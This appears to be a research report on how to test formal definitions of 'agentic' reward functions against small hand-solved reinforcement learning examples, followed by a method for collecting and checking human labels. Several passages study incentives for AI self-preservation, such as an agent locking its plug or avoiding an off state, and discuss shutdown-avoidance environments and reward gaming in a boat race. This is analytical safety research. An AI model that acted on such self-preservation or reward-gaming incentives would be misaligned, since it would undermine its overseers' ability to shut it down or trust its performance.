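# Testing formal definitions of agency in reinforcement learning against simple examples

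## What it means to call a reward function agentic

Reinforcement learning is the study of how a decision-maker can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward function assigns a number, the reward, to each event that can occur in the decision-maker's environment. Some reward functions seem to require planning. For example, to earn a reward for reaching the far end of a locked building, the decision-maker has to look ahead, find keys and stay in working order until the end. Others, such as a reward for pressing a button that is always within reach, seem to require only a reflex. Some researchers in AI safety call the first kind agentic and the second kind non-agentic, but they have no agreed definition of the difference. Researchers can check any proposed definition against examples small enough to solve by hand.

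### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines it by six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. A thermostat can illustrate all six parts.

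The room has two states, cold and comfortable. At each step the thermostat takes one of two actions, heating or not heating. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. Whatever the current state, heating always makes the next state comfortable, and not heating does so half the time. ("Markov" means that these probabilities depend on nothing earlier than the current state.) The room starts cold. The reward is 1 for each step that ends with the room comfortable and 0 for each step that ends with it cold.

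The discount rate makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 0.9 of its face value, two steps later for 0.81, and so on. The return is the discounted sum of all the rewards along one run. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the expected return from that state onward. Always heating, for instance, earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. The thermostat has only four policies that do without randomness:

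| Policy | Value when cold | Value when comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Always heat | 10 | 10 |
| Heat only when comfortable | 9.09 | 10 |
| Heat only when cold | 6.90 | 6.55 |
| Never heat | 5 | 5 |

Each row comes from a pair of equations that relate the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. For the third row, they are V(cold) = 1 + 0.9 V(comfortable) and V(comfortable) = 0.5 [1 + 0.9 V(comfortable)] + 0.5 [0.9 V(cold)]. That row describes what real thermostats do, but it ranks only third because this reward function does not penalize heating.

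The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. If the thermostat always heats from the next step on, heating now is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and not heating is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5. Heating is therefore the optimal action in both states, and an optimal policy is one that takes only optimal actions. Skalse and Abate point out that a policy can get the highest possible return without being optimal in this sense, if it would choose suboptimal actions only in states it never reaches. "Heat only when comfortable" is such a policy in a room that starts out comfortable, because it keeps the room comfortable and so never reaches the cold state, where it would fail to heat.

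Conventions for the discount factor γ vary, and some of the differences matter for a definition of agency. The textbook treatment in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows γ = 0, in which case only the next reward counts. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) omits γ and ranks policies by their long-run average reward per step. The first two rows of the table tie on that measure, because one cold spell at the start doesn't change an average over infinitely many steps.

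Writers also differ over what the reward may depend on. *Reinforcement Learning* treats R(s, a, s'), which depends on the next state s', as interchangeable with R(s, a), which does not. Skalse and Abate point out that the two are equivalent only for one particular transition function. With a working heater, the reward for comfort averages 1 for heating and 0.5 for not heating, so a table with those two numbers ranks all policies the same way. If the heater breaks and heating also brings comfort only half the time, the reward for comfort averages 0.5 for both actions, but the table still gives 1 for heating. Comparing the same reward function across several environments therefore requires R(s, a, s').

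### Reward function, policy and system

People apply the word "agentic" to three different things: reward functions, policies and systems. A reward function defines what counts as success, a policy is a pattern of behaviour, and a system is the device, animal or program that produces the behaviour. In a room with one heater and a reward for comfort, for example, the optimal policy might be to heat always. A heater with its switch jammed on follows that policy perfectly, but hardly anyone would call the jammed switch an agent. Similarly, a lookup table and a program that searches many moves ahead can choose identical actions in every state. Reinforcement learning conventionally calls the decision-maker "the agent" in both cases, so the name doesn't show whether a system is agentic.

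The essay *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* distinguishes between the first two. A "success metric" is the output of the reward function, and "target states" are the states that a learned policy leads the agent to pursue. Agents typically come to pursue target states because they have optimised for a metric, but describing one does not describe the other.

Much of the philosophical literature on agency concerns systems. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) adopts a 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, under which a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. The paper uses a thermostat as its example. It argues that whether a system has agency depends on a reference frame, roughly the standpoint from which someone describes the system, and that this would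 remain true under other definitions of agency.

The rest of this report focuses on reward functions. It includes definitions of agency made for policies and systems when they can be applied to a reward function, usually by finding its optimal policy and applying the definition to that policy. This loses information, because different reward functions can have the same optimal policy.

### Skalse's problem

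In February 2025, Joar Skalse posed the question in its present form, asking whether the distinction between agentic and non-agentic preferences can be formalised. Skalse observed that some people have the intuition that agentic preferences give rise to convergent instrumental goals and that non-agentic preferences do not. The question was one of a set of open problems in the theory of reward learning. Reward learning is the attempt to infer from data a reward function that captures what people want.

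A convergent instrumental goal is something that helps with a very wide range of final goals, so agents with very different aims have reason to pursue it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the usual candidates, which include self-preservation, resources, information and keeping one's options open. Self-preservation is a candidate because an agent that no longer exists cannot act to achieve its goals, whatever they are.

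Claims about instrumental convergence are usually about most goals. Tarsney models them by drawing an agent's goal at random and asking what the agent would probably pursue. Skalse's question is about one reward function at a time, and a single reward function can be an exception to what holds for most. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives an example of such an exception, an agent that values its own shutdown. The intuition Skalse reported could turn out false only if "agentic" means something other than "gives rise to convergent instrumental goals", such as "requires planning". Otherwise, the intuition is true by definition.

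Skalse suggested that agentic preferences might just be sparse reward functions, which give zero reward on all but a few transitions. The suggestion fails in this simple form because potential shaping, a standard way of rewriting a reward function, can make the reward non-zero almost everywhere without changing how policies rank. The rest of the problem is about how the definition could be used, including whether agentic reward functions lie far from others on a suitable measure of distance, and whether the usual methods of reward learning tend to produce them, and under what assumptions. A companion problem is to determine which reward functions create an incentive for convergent instrumental goals, and whether one could translate such a reward function into another that does not.

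*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse's introduction to the wider programme, gives a reason to ask whether reward functions are agentic even though language models learn mostly from examples. Imitation can produce a chess program about as good as the best human players, or slightly better, but the program has to maximise something to invent strategies that no human knows. Skalse therefore expects that people will at some point give an AI system a reward function to optimise in a large, open-ended domain, and wants to know beforehand how that could go wrong. Convergent instrumental goals are one candidate failure mode. "Reinforcement learning" can mean a type of problem or a family of algorithms, and the programme studies the problem, so the argument does not depend on how the system is trained.

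### The 2026 project and its questions

A year later the problem became a project in SPAR, a programme that matches mentors with people who want to do research on AI safety. It appears in the spring 2026 list as "Define Agentic Preferences", with Skalse as mentor. The aim is to define mathematically how agentic a given reward function is and to study the definition's properties. One participant's unsigned notes, *Joar questions*, contain the questions Skalse asked the group and the participant's own answers.

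The participant prefers to treat agency as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property. They would let the score be any real number, with negative values for an entity that wastes its resources or plans to its own harm. This confuses two of the things that can be called agentic, systems and reward functions, because only a system can waste resources.

The participant thinks that whether a reward function counts as agentic obviously should not depend on the environment. The participant argues that one can always find an environment in which a reward function prompts no agentic behaviour, so a score that varied with the environment would measure the environment rather than the reward function. Safety is another motive, because a system that looks harmless in one environment may do damage in another.

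The thermostat example suggests that the matter is less obvious. Suppose that at the end of each step there is a one-in-ten chance that someone permanently unplugs the heater, leaving the room cold. The thermostat can spend one step locking the plug in place, which ends the danger at once but prevents heating during that step. With γ = 0.9, locking immediately has an expected return of 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, while heating without ever locking has an expected return of 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. The optimal agent therefore locks the plug, which is a simple form of self-preservation. The reward function is the same as in the original room, where the agent had nothing to protect. The discount factor also matters, since the optimal agent doesn't lock the plug when γ is below two-thirds.

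A comparison within the original room gives the participant's view some support. In that room, the reward for comfort ranks all policies identically to a reward of 1 for pressing the heat button, whatever happens to the room. This is because every policy's expected return for comfort equals 5 plus half its expected return for pressing. A definition that considers only this room and respects the ranking of policies must therefore classify both reward functions the same way, even though the reward for pressing looks like a pure reflex. The rankings differ only when the environment changes, for instance when the heater breaks. One could score a reward function over a collection of environments instead, but then someone has to choose the collection.

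Two of Skalse's questions concern behaviour: how far ahead an agent must plan to do well, and how much it loses if it sometimes acts at random or the environment sometimes changes at random. In the original thermostat example, the agent loses 10 − 9.5 = 0.5 from one wrong action and recovers fully on the next step. The participant resists making planning the criterion and offers the example of a bacterium that swims towards food. It senses whether the concentration of a chemical is rising or falling and steers accordingly, with no model of its own flagella or speed. On the participant's account, such agents can still pursue instrumental goals. This is a good argument against equating agency in a *system* with planning, but a weaker one against a planning criterion for reward functions. An agent may well need to plan to do as well as possible on a reward for finding food, even though bacteria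 get by without planning.

The next questions are whether the definition agrees with intuition on a few simple environments and reward functions, some of which seem agentic and some not, whether it ever calls a non-agentic reward function agentic or the reverse, and whether there is a reason to expect it to be a sensible definition. The participant mentions an agent that worries a great deal and does nothing, and another that reaches its goal instantly, but does not turn either into an environment with states, actions and rewards, so the definition cannot yet be computed for them.

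Skalse also asked whether two reward functions that express the same preferences between policies are classified the same way under the definition. The last two questions are what share of random reward functions are agentic, and what share of those written for actual reinforcement learning environments are. The participant leaves the second open and answers the first with a formula. If a reward function is a list of n numbers between 0 and M, and every function within ε of one ideal agentic function at each of the n places counts as agentic, then the agentic share is about (2ε/M)ⁿ. With 2ε/M = 0.01 and n = 10, that is 10⁻²⁰. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, reaches the same formula from a definition that combines curiosity with empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. Kapelko concludes that agentic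 functions fill a vanishingly small part of the space of reward functions.

The formula cannot support that conclusion because nothing in it is specific to agency. A band of width ε around any reward function, even the most reflexive one, contains the same tiny share of the possible reward functions, as long as the function stays away from the limits 0 and M. The count also breaks the invariance that Skalse asked for. Doubling every reward leaves an agent's preferences unchanged but can move a function far outside the band. A useful estimate would have to start from a definition that passes the invariance check and then apply it to many randomly drawn reward functions.

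### The test in outline

Together, the questions form a procedure. The first step is to build a few environments that are small enough to solve exactly, each with one or more reward functions. The second is to label each reward function by intuition as agentic, non-agentic or disputed, and to record the label before computing anything, because it is hard to keep an intuition independent of a result one already knows. The label for the thermostat would be "disputed".

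The candidate definition, which is the formula or rule under test, then has to pass the invariance check. This comes before the examples because it takes little work, and because a candidate whose verdict changes when someone merely rewrites the reward function can be made to agree with almost any label. Next, one computes the candidate's verdict on each example and compares it with the label. A reward function with a non-agentic label and an agentic verdict is a false positive, and the reverse is a false negative. Either error is a reason to revise the candidate, or occasionally to reconsider the label. One then tests the revised candidate on all the old examples and some new ones, since a formula adjusted to fit a few small cases may fit only those.

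## Building a set of small environments and reward functions

Nine examples are enough to show how the test works. Each label applies to a reward function in the environment paired with that function.

| Example | States | Actions | Transitions | Reward | Optimal value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | one | pull, wait | nothing changes | 1 for pulling | 10 | non-agentic |
| Prize corridor | cells 0 to 5, start in 0 | forward, back | one cell in the chosen direction; back in cell 0 stays put; entering 5 ends the run | 1 for entering 5 | 0.6561 | agentic |
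| Shaped corridor | as prize corridor | as prize corridor | as prize corridor | as prize corridor, plus potential shaping by its optimal values | 0 | agentic |
| Button corridor | as prize corridor | as prize corridor | as prize corridor | 1 for choosing back, in any cell | 10 | non-agentic |
| Conveyor | as prize corridor | as prize corridor | every action moves the agent one cell forward; entering 5 ends the run | 1 for entering 5 | 0.6561 | non-agentic |
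| Key corridor | cells 0 to 3, with or without the key; start in 1 without it | forward, back | one cell in the chosen direction, staying put at either end; entering 0 gives the agent the key; entering 3 with the key ends the run | 1 for entering 3 with the key | 0.729 | agentic |
| Room reward | start, off, hub, three rooms | at the start: off or hub; in the hub: one of three rooms | the off state and the rooms are permanent | 1 for each step that ends in one particular room | 9 | agentic |
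| Off reward | as room reward | as room reward | as room reward | 1 for each step that ends in the off state | 10 | non-agentic |
| Thermostat | cold, comfortable; start cold | heat, don't heat | heating makes the next state comfortable; not heating does so half the time | 1 for each step that ends comfortable | 10 | disputed |

The optimal value is the expected return from the start state under an optimal policy. Every example uses a discount factor of 0.9, because if it varied, it could cause differences in verdicts that seemed to come from the reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), which illustrates a formal definition on a toy grid, treats the discount factor as part of the designer's preferences, alongside the reward function.

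### Values and labels

The lever is the simplest example of a reflex. Pulling it at every step has a value of 10. The agent's actions don't affect what it can do later, so it has nothing to plan.

In the prize corridor, the agent needs five steps to reach cell 5. Only the last step earns a reward, which is discounted over the four steps before it to 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. Working backwards from the end, the values are 1 in cell 4, 0.9 in cell 3, 0.81 in cell 2, 0.729 in cell 1 and 0.6561 in cell 0. The label is "agentic" because neither action earns an immediate reward in cells 0 to 3, so an agent that considered only the next reward would have no reason there to prefer forward to back.

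In the button corridor, the agent can stay in cell 0 by choosing "back" forever, which earns 10. The label is "non-agentic" because the next reward alone is enough to identify the best action in every cell.

The two labels differ because the corridors differ in how much of the future an agent has to consider to find out that a policy is optimal. The optimal policy is to always go forward in the prize corridor and to always go back in the button corridor. Both policies are as simple as a reflex, so the complexity of the policy cannot explain why the labels differ.

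The shaped corridor is the prize corridor with its rewards disguised by shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to each reward. The potential Φ assigns a number to each state, here the state's optimal value in the prize corridor. Every step forward now earns exactly 0, and every step back earns a negative reward, from −0.066 in cell 0 to −0.19 in cell 4. Cell 5 has potential 0 because, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains, shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of policies only if all terminal states have potential 0.

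The shaped corridor is labelled "agentic" because its reward function expresses the same preferences between policies as the prize corridor's. Many people's first intuition would be "non-agentic", since an agent can act optimally there by looking at the next reward alone. The label therefore rests more on a principle than on intuition, and someone who uses "agentic" to describe the signal a learner receives, rather than the preferences behind it, will reject the label.

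The conveyor has the same reward function as the prize corridor. The reward is still five steps away, but the agent gets it whatever it does, so every policy has a value of 0.6561. Since the two examples have different labels, any definition that ignores the environment must get one of them wrong. The participant in the SPAR project who wanted a definition independent of the environment would have to reject one of the two labels. The labels assume that agency depends on the environment, so a test of a definition that ignores the environment should report this pair separately.

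In the key corridor, the agent starts one cell from the key and two cells from the prize. The best route goes back to cell 0 for the key and then forward to cell 3 for the prize, which takes four steps and is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. An agent that goes to cell 2 first, then turns back for the key, needs six steps, which lowers the value to 0.59. Picking up the key gives no reward by itself, so fetching it is an instrumental goal in the simplest sense, and the label is "agentic".

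*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* fits an instrumental goal into an even smaller environment, with three states and two actions. The reward is 0 in a common state, −1 in an instrumental state and a large positive number in a terminal state. The agent can reach the terminal state only through the instrumental state, so it has to accept a negative reward on the way, whereas getting the key only takes time.

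The last environment with a choice of destinations simplifies one by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes. In theirs, the first move leads to permanent shutdown or into one of two rooms, and each room has further states that the agent can move between. This version uses permanent rooms instead, which makes the values easy to compute. The room reward begins on the second step and is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The off reward begins on the first step and is worth 10. The label on the room reward is "agentic" because the agent must stay out of the off state to earn anything. The off reward gives it no reason to stay on, so the label is "non-agentic".

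This pair is flawed because its examples differ in how far ahead the agent must look as well as in whether it must stay on. The rewarded room is two steps away, but the off state is only one. Adding an empty waiting room before the off state would make the distances equal and lower the off reward's value to 9. A definition based on planning might then classify both examples the same way, while one based on self-preservation would still distinguish them.

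The thermostat is labeled "disputed" because it is rewarded for a condition of the room, which sounds like a goal, yet choosing the best action never requires looking beyond the next step. Researchers can report how a definition classifies the thermostat, but they should not count the result as right or wrong.

### Design rules

Small environments allow exact answers. The agent acts in five cells of the prize corridor and has two actions in each, so ten action values describe the example completely. If we instead trained an agent on each reward function and watched what it did, its behaviour would also reflect the training algorithm. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) studies this problem in small navigation tasks with a goal and lava. Shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but PPO, a common training algorithm, learns from rescaled rewards for single steps and sums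 over short stretches, not from the return of the whole run. The paper predicts that shaping will cause more deaths in the lava early in training, although entering the lava is never optimal. Agents could similarly learn at different speeds in the prize corridor and the shaped corridor, even though the two reward functions express the same preferences.

*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) uses small deterministic grids of 8 by 8 and 12 by 12 cells because its analysis requires knowing exactly what a trained policy does in every cell.

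The agent also sees the full state in all nine examples. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the same choice in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, their study of how a language model navigates a grid. Full observability let them compute optimal policies with standard algorithms and rule out memory, uncertainty about the surroundings and the need to explore as explanations for the model's behaviour.

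Examples can also be generated at random instead of built by hand. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) generated 10,000 deterministic environments with 10 states and 4 actions each, also with γ = 0.9. It computed optimal policies for half of them and assigned random policies to the rest, so every policy could be labelled without human judgement. However, these labels record whether a policy is optimal, not whether a reward function is agentic. Few people would have any intuition about a random table of transitions and rewards, so random environments are more useful for checking a definition's mathematical properties, such as invariance, than for checking whether it matches intuition.

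Another rule is to include minimal pairs, examples that differ in one component and have different labels. The term comes from linguistics, where "pat" and "bat" show that p and b are distinct sounds in English. The prize and button corridors differ only in the reward, as do the examples with the room and off rewards. The prize corridor and the conveyor differ only in the transitions. A definition that relies only on what the two examples in a pair share will give both the same label, and one of those labels will be wrong.

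Skalse suggests that agentic reward functions are sparse, and testing this idea shows why both types of pair are necessary. Only one of the ten combinations of cell and action in the prize corridor earns a reward, compared with five in the button corridor, so sparsity separates these two correctly. But it misclassifies the conveyor as agentic, because only two of the ten combinations there earn a reward, although the agent has nothing to plan.

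*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies a similar idea to training. In one of its grid environments, the true goal is to reach a piece of cheese and a proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. Some levels distinguish between the two goals and others do not, and the paper controls the proportion of each in training. If the cheese is in the corner, an agent that walks there could have learned either goal. Similarly, an example on which all candidate definitions agree does not help determine which is best.

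Arghal and colleagues used a matched control to isolate the effect of a single object. They built grids with two equally short paths to the goal and a useless key on one of them, along with identical grids without the key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, but with 100 pairs of runs, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Exact calculation on the nine examples avoids this problem because it involves no sampling.

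Minimal pairs catch definitions that miss a real difference. The shaped corridor catches the opposite error, treating two ways of writing the same preferences as different. The last rule is to leave disputed cases out of the score, because otherwise a definition's score could depend on whose intuition the researcher adopted. Without the thermostat, the set has four agentic and four non-agentic examples, so a definition that always gives the same answer gets half of them right.

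### How examples go wrong

Vivid names for the parts of an environment can influence how people label its reward function. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, introduce their measure with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and then moves left or right. They observe that a mouse that always moves towards the cheese seems goal-directed. The same mathematics describes a panel with two lights and two buttons, and a reward for pressing the button next to the light that is on. Few people would say that this reward calls for an agent. The example suits their purpose, which is to measure how well a goal explains behaviour, but the mouse could mislead someone who used the example to label reward functions.

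"Prize", "key" and "off" have the same drawback. One remedy is to replace the names of states and actions with letters and see whether people still give the examples the same labels. Language models may need this check too. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door from a grid but left the key, their model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. They did not test whether the name caused this, but the word "key" could similarly affect how a model labels reward functions.

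Surface features also influence agents that see images instead of words. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and then offered them 276 different pairs of objects. The agents' choices depended more on shape than on colour, although the training reward did not favour shape. The nine examples have no visual appearance, but a definition could still depend on arbitrary features such as the order of the cells. Numbering the corridor from the other end and swapping the names of the actions would help check for this. In similar checks, Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated and transposed their grids and swapped the start with the goal, and found no significant change in the model's performance.

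A definition could also score perfectly by measuring size if every agentic example were larger than every non-agentic one. In the project notes *Implementation*, every grid (four actions) scored higher than every chain (two actions). Eight of the nine examples have undisputed labels. Of these, the lever has one state, the key corridor has seven, and the other six have six each. A rule based only on the number of states can get at most five of the eight labels right.

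The optimal values are a more serious weakness. A rule that classifies a reward function as non-agentic whenever its optimal value is 10 gets seven of the eight examples right, all but the conveyor. This rule is a bad definition because halving every reward in the lever example would change the classification without changing what the agent prefers. A score of seven out of eight is therefore weak evidence for a definition that has not passed the invariance check.

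Ties between optimal policies are a separate problem, because many definitions require an optimal policy as input, and if there are several, the verdict can depend on which one the software returns. In the conveyor, every policy is optimal. With the off reward, the three rooms are equally worthless, so the agent's choice in the hub is arbitrary, although an optimal agent never reaches the hub. Each of the other examples has a single optimal policy.

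Ties between policies can affect a score even when it doesn't matter which policy the agent chooses. The measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose is guaranteed to reach its maximum for a policy that is uniquely optimal, or uniquely the worst, for the utility function. They tested it on a small grid with a cliff and varied the size of the goal from one to four squares. A larger goal can give an agent more equally good routes, so its choice of route provides less evidence about what it is trying to achieve. Someone building examples can also create ties by accident. For example, if the software requires three actions in every state, two of the actions at the start of the room environment must lead to the same place.

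The way a run ends can introduce an unintended incentive. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the optimal behaviour in the lever example, which never ends, but it can reverse it in the prize corridor. With an extra reward of c per step, an agent in cell 4 can enter cell 5 and earn 1 + c, or walk back and forth forever and earn 10c. If c is greater than one-ninth, the optimal agent never takes the prize. It would appear to protect its own existence, but only because the run ends in cell 5.

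A penalty for each step has the opposite effect. The agents in Brown and Young's mazes received 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step, for up to 200 steps. An agent that never reached the goal received −20 in total, a penalty far larger than the reward for reaching it. Such penalties are a sensible way to speed up training, but in a test of definitions they make it unclear whether the agent is trying to reach the goal or to end the run.

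The nine examples have no step penalties, but this problem still occurs among them. In the button corridor, going forward normally reduces the agent's total reward by 1, but in cell 4 it reduces it by 10, because the run ends and the agent loses all later rewards. A definition based on the worst possible mistake would count this one, even though the agent never needs to know about it. Removing the ending from only the button corridor would solve this, but the prize and button corridors would then no longer be a minimal pair.

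The prize corridor has a deeper ambiguity because the agent gets the prize at the moment the run ends. Research on shutdown offers a way to separate getting the prize from ending the run. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) built grids in which the agent collects coins and can press a button to delay the end of the run. In one grid, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button, and the longer run lets the agent reach a more valuable coin. They measure how well an agent collects coins against the best possible result for a run of the same length. In the prize corridor, this measure could not distinguish between runs of the same length, because they all earn the same return. A tenth example could fix this by letting the run continue after the agent takes the prize.

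None of the nine examples has a time limit. A limit would add another complication, because the best action can depend on the time left. For example, an agent in cell 0 of the prize corridor with three steps left cannot reach the prize, so all its actions tie. The state would have to include the time left, and a limit of 20 steps would turn the five cells into 100 states.

### Environments that researchers already use

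Cliff walking is a standard exercise from Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook. In *Cliff Walking*, the version in the widely used Gymnasium software library, the agent crosses a 4 by 12 grid from one bottom corner to the other. The cells between those corners are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of -1, and stepping off the cliff gives -100 and returns the agent to the start. Excluding the cliff and the goal leaves 37 states with four actions each, or 148 action values.

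Cliff walking would add a danger close to the best route, which none of the nine examples has, but it would also mix several incentives. Avoiding the cliff requires looking only one step ahead, reaching the goal requires 13 steps, and the penalty for each step gives the agent a reason to end the run. R Documentation's *Cliff Walking Gridworld MDP* notes that the textbook version has no discounting, so the total penalty is 13 for the best route and infinite for wandering for ever. With γ = 0.9, the totals are about 7.5 and 10, so the discount factor alone turns an unlimited penalty for never arriving into a small one. Isolating the cliff's effect on a verdict would require a matching grid without it.

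Chain problems are closer to the prize corridor. Researchers have long used them to test whether learning algorithms explore enough to find distant rewards. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, DeepMind, 2019), a collection of diagnostic experiments, includes a later variant called "deep sea". The agent starts in the top left corner of a square grid with N rows and moves down one row per step, either to the left or to the right. Each move to the right gives a reward of −0.01/N, but an agent that goes right every time receives an extra reward of 1.

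Deep sea would add an example in which the next reward always favours the wrong action. In the nine examples, the next reward is sometimes uninformative but never misleading. A simpler way to add a misleading reward is to give a reward of 0.01 for each step back in the prize corridor. Going back forever would then be worth 0.1, still much less than the 0.6561 for going forward. Deep sea is hard for learning algorithms because random behaviour finds the reward with a probability of only 2⁻ᴺ, but this is irrelevant to a definition that takes the transitions as given.

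Osband and colleagues wanted each experiment to be targeted, simple, challenging, scalable and fast. Difficulty matters only for learners, but scalability would also be useful here. A corridor that takes n steps has an optimal value of 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, and varying n would show whether a definition's score rises gradually with distance or jumps.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known small environments for studying unsafe behaviour. They are grids of at most 10 by 10 cells, partly because simple environments limit confounding factors. Each environment has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers actually want. A label plays a similar role in testing a definition of agency, because the definition must not use it as an input.

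Their off-switch environment would add a case of self-preservation under uncertainty. To reach the goal, the agent has to cross a cell where it has a 50% chance of getting stuck until the end of the run. It can prevent this by detouring to press a button. The drawback is again the reward, which is 50 for the goal and −1 for each step, up to 100 steps. An agent that gets stuck scores −100, while one that reaches the goal in ten steps scores about 40. Of this 140-point difference, 90 points come from the step penalty and only 50 from the goal.

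In another environment, the agent can drink whisky for a reward of 5 on its way to a gold coin worth 50, but drinking it makes most of the agent's later actions random. This environment would add an incentive that the nine examples lack, which is for the agent to preserve its own competence. Modelling it as a Markov decision process requires the state to record whether the agent has drunk the whisky, as the key corridor's state records whether the agent has the key.

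The boat race would test whether people label the reward function as written, as they have to, or label what its designers had in mind. The designers want the agent to sail laps around a track, and they give it 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. But it can earn just as much by stepping back and forth on one arrow tile. Someone who thinks of the race will probably label the reward function "agentic", while someone who works out the optimal policy will see that repeating those two steps is enough.

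## Collecting intuitive judgements and deciding how far to trust them

Each label on the nine examples is supported by an argument, but one person could have written all of them. Before using such labels as a standard, a researcher has to find out whether other people would give the same ones, and what besides the reward function might influence their judgements.

### A labelling procedure

Judges should see the reward function and the transitions without a story. For the prize corridor, that means a sheet with six states, A to F, and two actions, x and y. The agent starts in A. Action x moves it one letter forward, and y moves it one letter back (or leaves it in A). Moving from E to F earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. The sheet also gives the discount factor, since a judge who imagines a very impatient agent may reasonably give a different answer.

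The wording of the question also affects the labels. If the researcher asks whether a reward function "calls for planning", the labels will favour definitions based on planning. If the researcher asks only whether it is "agentic", judges may interpret the word differently. One solution is to ask the open question and have judges write a sentence explaining their answer. Two people may both label the off reward non-agentic, one because the off state is a single step away and the other because the agent has no reason to stay on. They might well disagree about the version with a waiting room before the off state, and the researcher could anticipate this from their written reasons.

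Judges should label the examples before anything is computed, and date the labels to show that they did. Ideally, they should not know which definitions are being tested, because someone who has spent a month on a planning-based definition is a poor judge of whether the thermostat counts as an agent.

When judges give absolute verdicts, two of them may order the examples identically and still disagree about whether the thermostat is "agentic", because one sets a lower bar. Asking which of two reward functions calls more for an agent avoids this. Nine examples make 36 pairs, and the answers also make it possible to check each judge's consistency. If a judge puts the key corridor above the room reward, the room reward above the thermostat and the thermostat above the key corridor, the answers form a cycle that no single score can reproduce. Nine examples contain 84 triples, and a judge who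 tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of them on average, or 21. Two or three cycles probably mean carelessness, but a judge who produces fifteen isn't using a single scale.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two judges label 20 reward functions:

| | Second judge: agentic | Second judge: non-agentic |
|---|---|---|
| First judge: agentic | 8 | 3 |
| First judge: non-agentic | 2 | 7 |

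They agree on 15 of 20, or 0.75. Some of that agreement would occur even if they labelled at random. The first judge says "agentic" 11 times (0.55) and the second 10 times (0.5), so two people who guessed at those rates would agree with probability 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.5. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, measures how far the judges got from chance agreement towards complete agreement:

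κ = (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

The judges' agreement was therefore halfway between chance and perfect agreement, a score of 0.5. With only 20 reward functions, the standard error of this estimate is about √(0.75 × 0.25 / 20) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.19, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.12 to 0.88. The judges very likely agree more than they would by chance, but the interval is too wide to tell whether their agreement is weak or strong. Halving its width would take about 80 reward functions.

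The judges' disagreements in the table also limit how closely any definition can match their labels. A definition can match both judges on the 15 items they agree on, but only one judge on each of the other five, so its average agreement with the two cannot exceed 17.5 out of 20, or 87.5%. Anyone who reports a higher figure has chosen one judge's labels over the other's. Those five items belong with the disputed cases and should not count towards the score.

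Kappa depends heavily on the mix of examples. Suppose the judges had again disagreed five times, three one way and two the other, but had agreed on "agentic" in the other 15 cases. Raw agreement would still be 0.75, but chance agreement would rise to 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78, so kappa would be slightly negative. A set with about as many agentic as non-agentic examples avoids this.

A high kappa means only that the judges agree. They may all be responding to the same irrelevant feature, and psychologists have long known that this happens easily when people judge agency.

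### How people attribute agency

For the classic experiment, *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" at one point. All the others described living beings, and 19 of them told a connected story.

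Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 students to treat the shapes as people and asked them questions such as "What kind of a person is the big triangle?" Of these, 35 described the triangle, a piece of cardboard, with words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully", and half explained the fight between the triangles as two men fighting over a woman. When Heider and Simmel showed the film backwards to 44 more students, all but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more.

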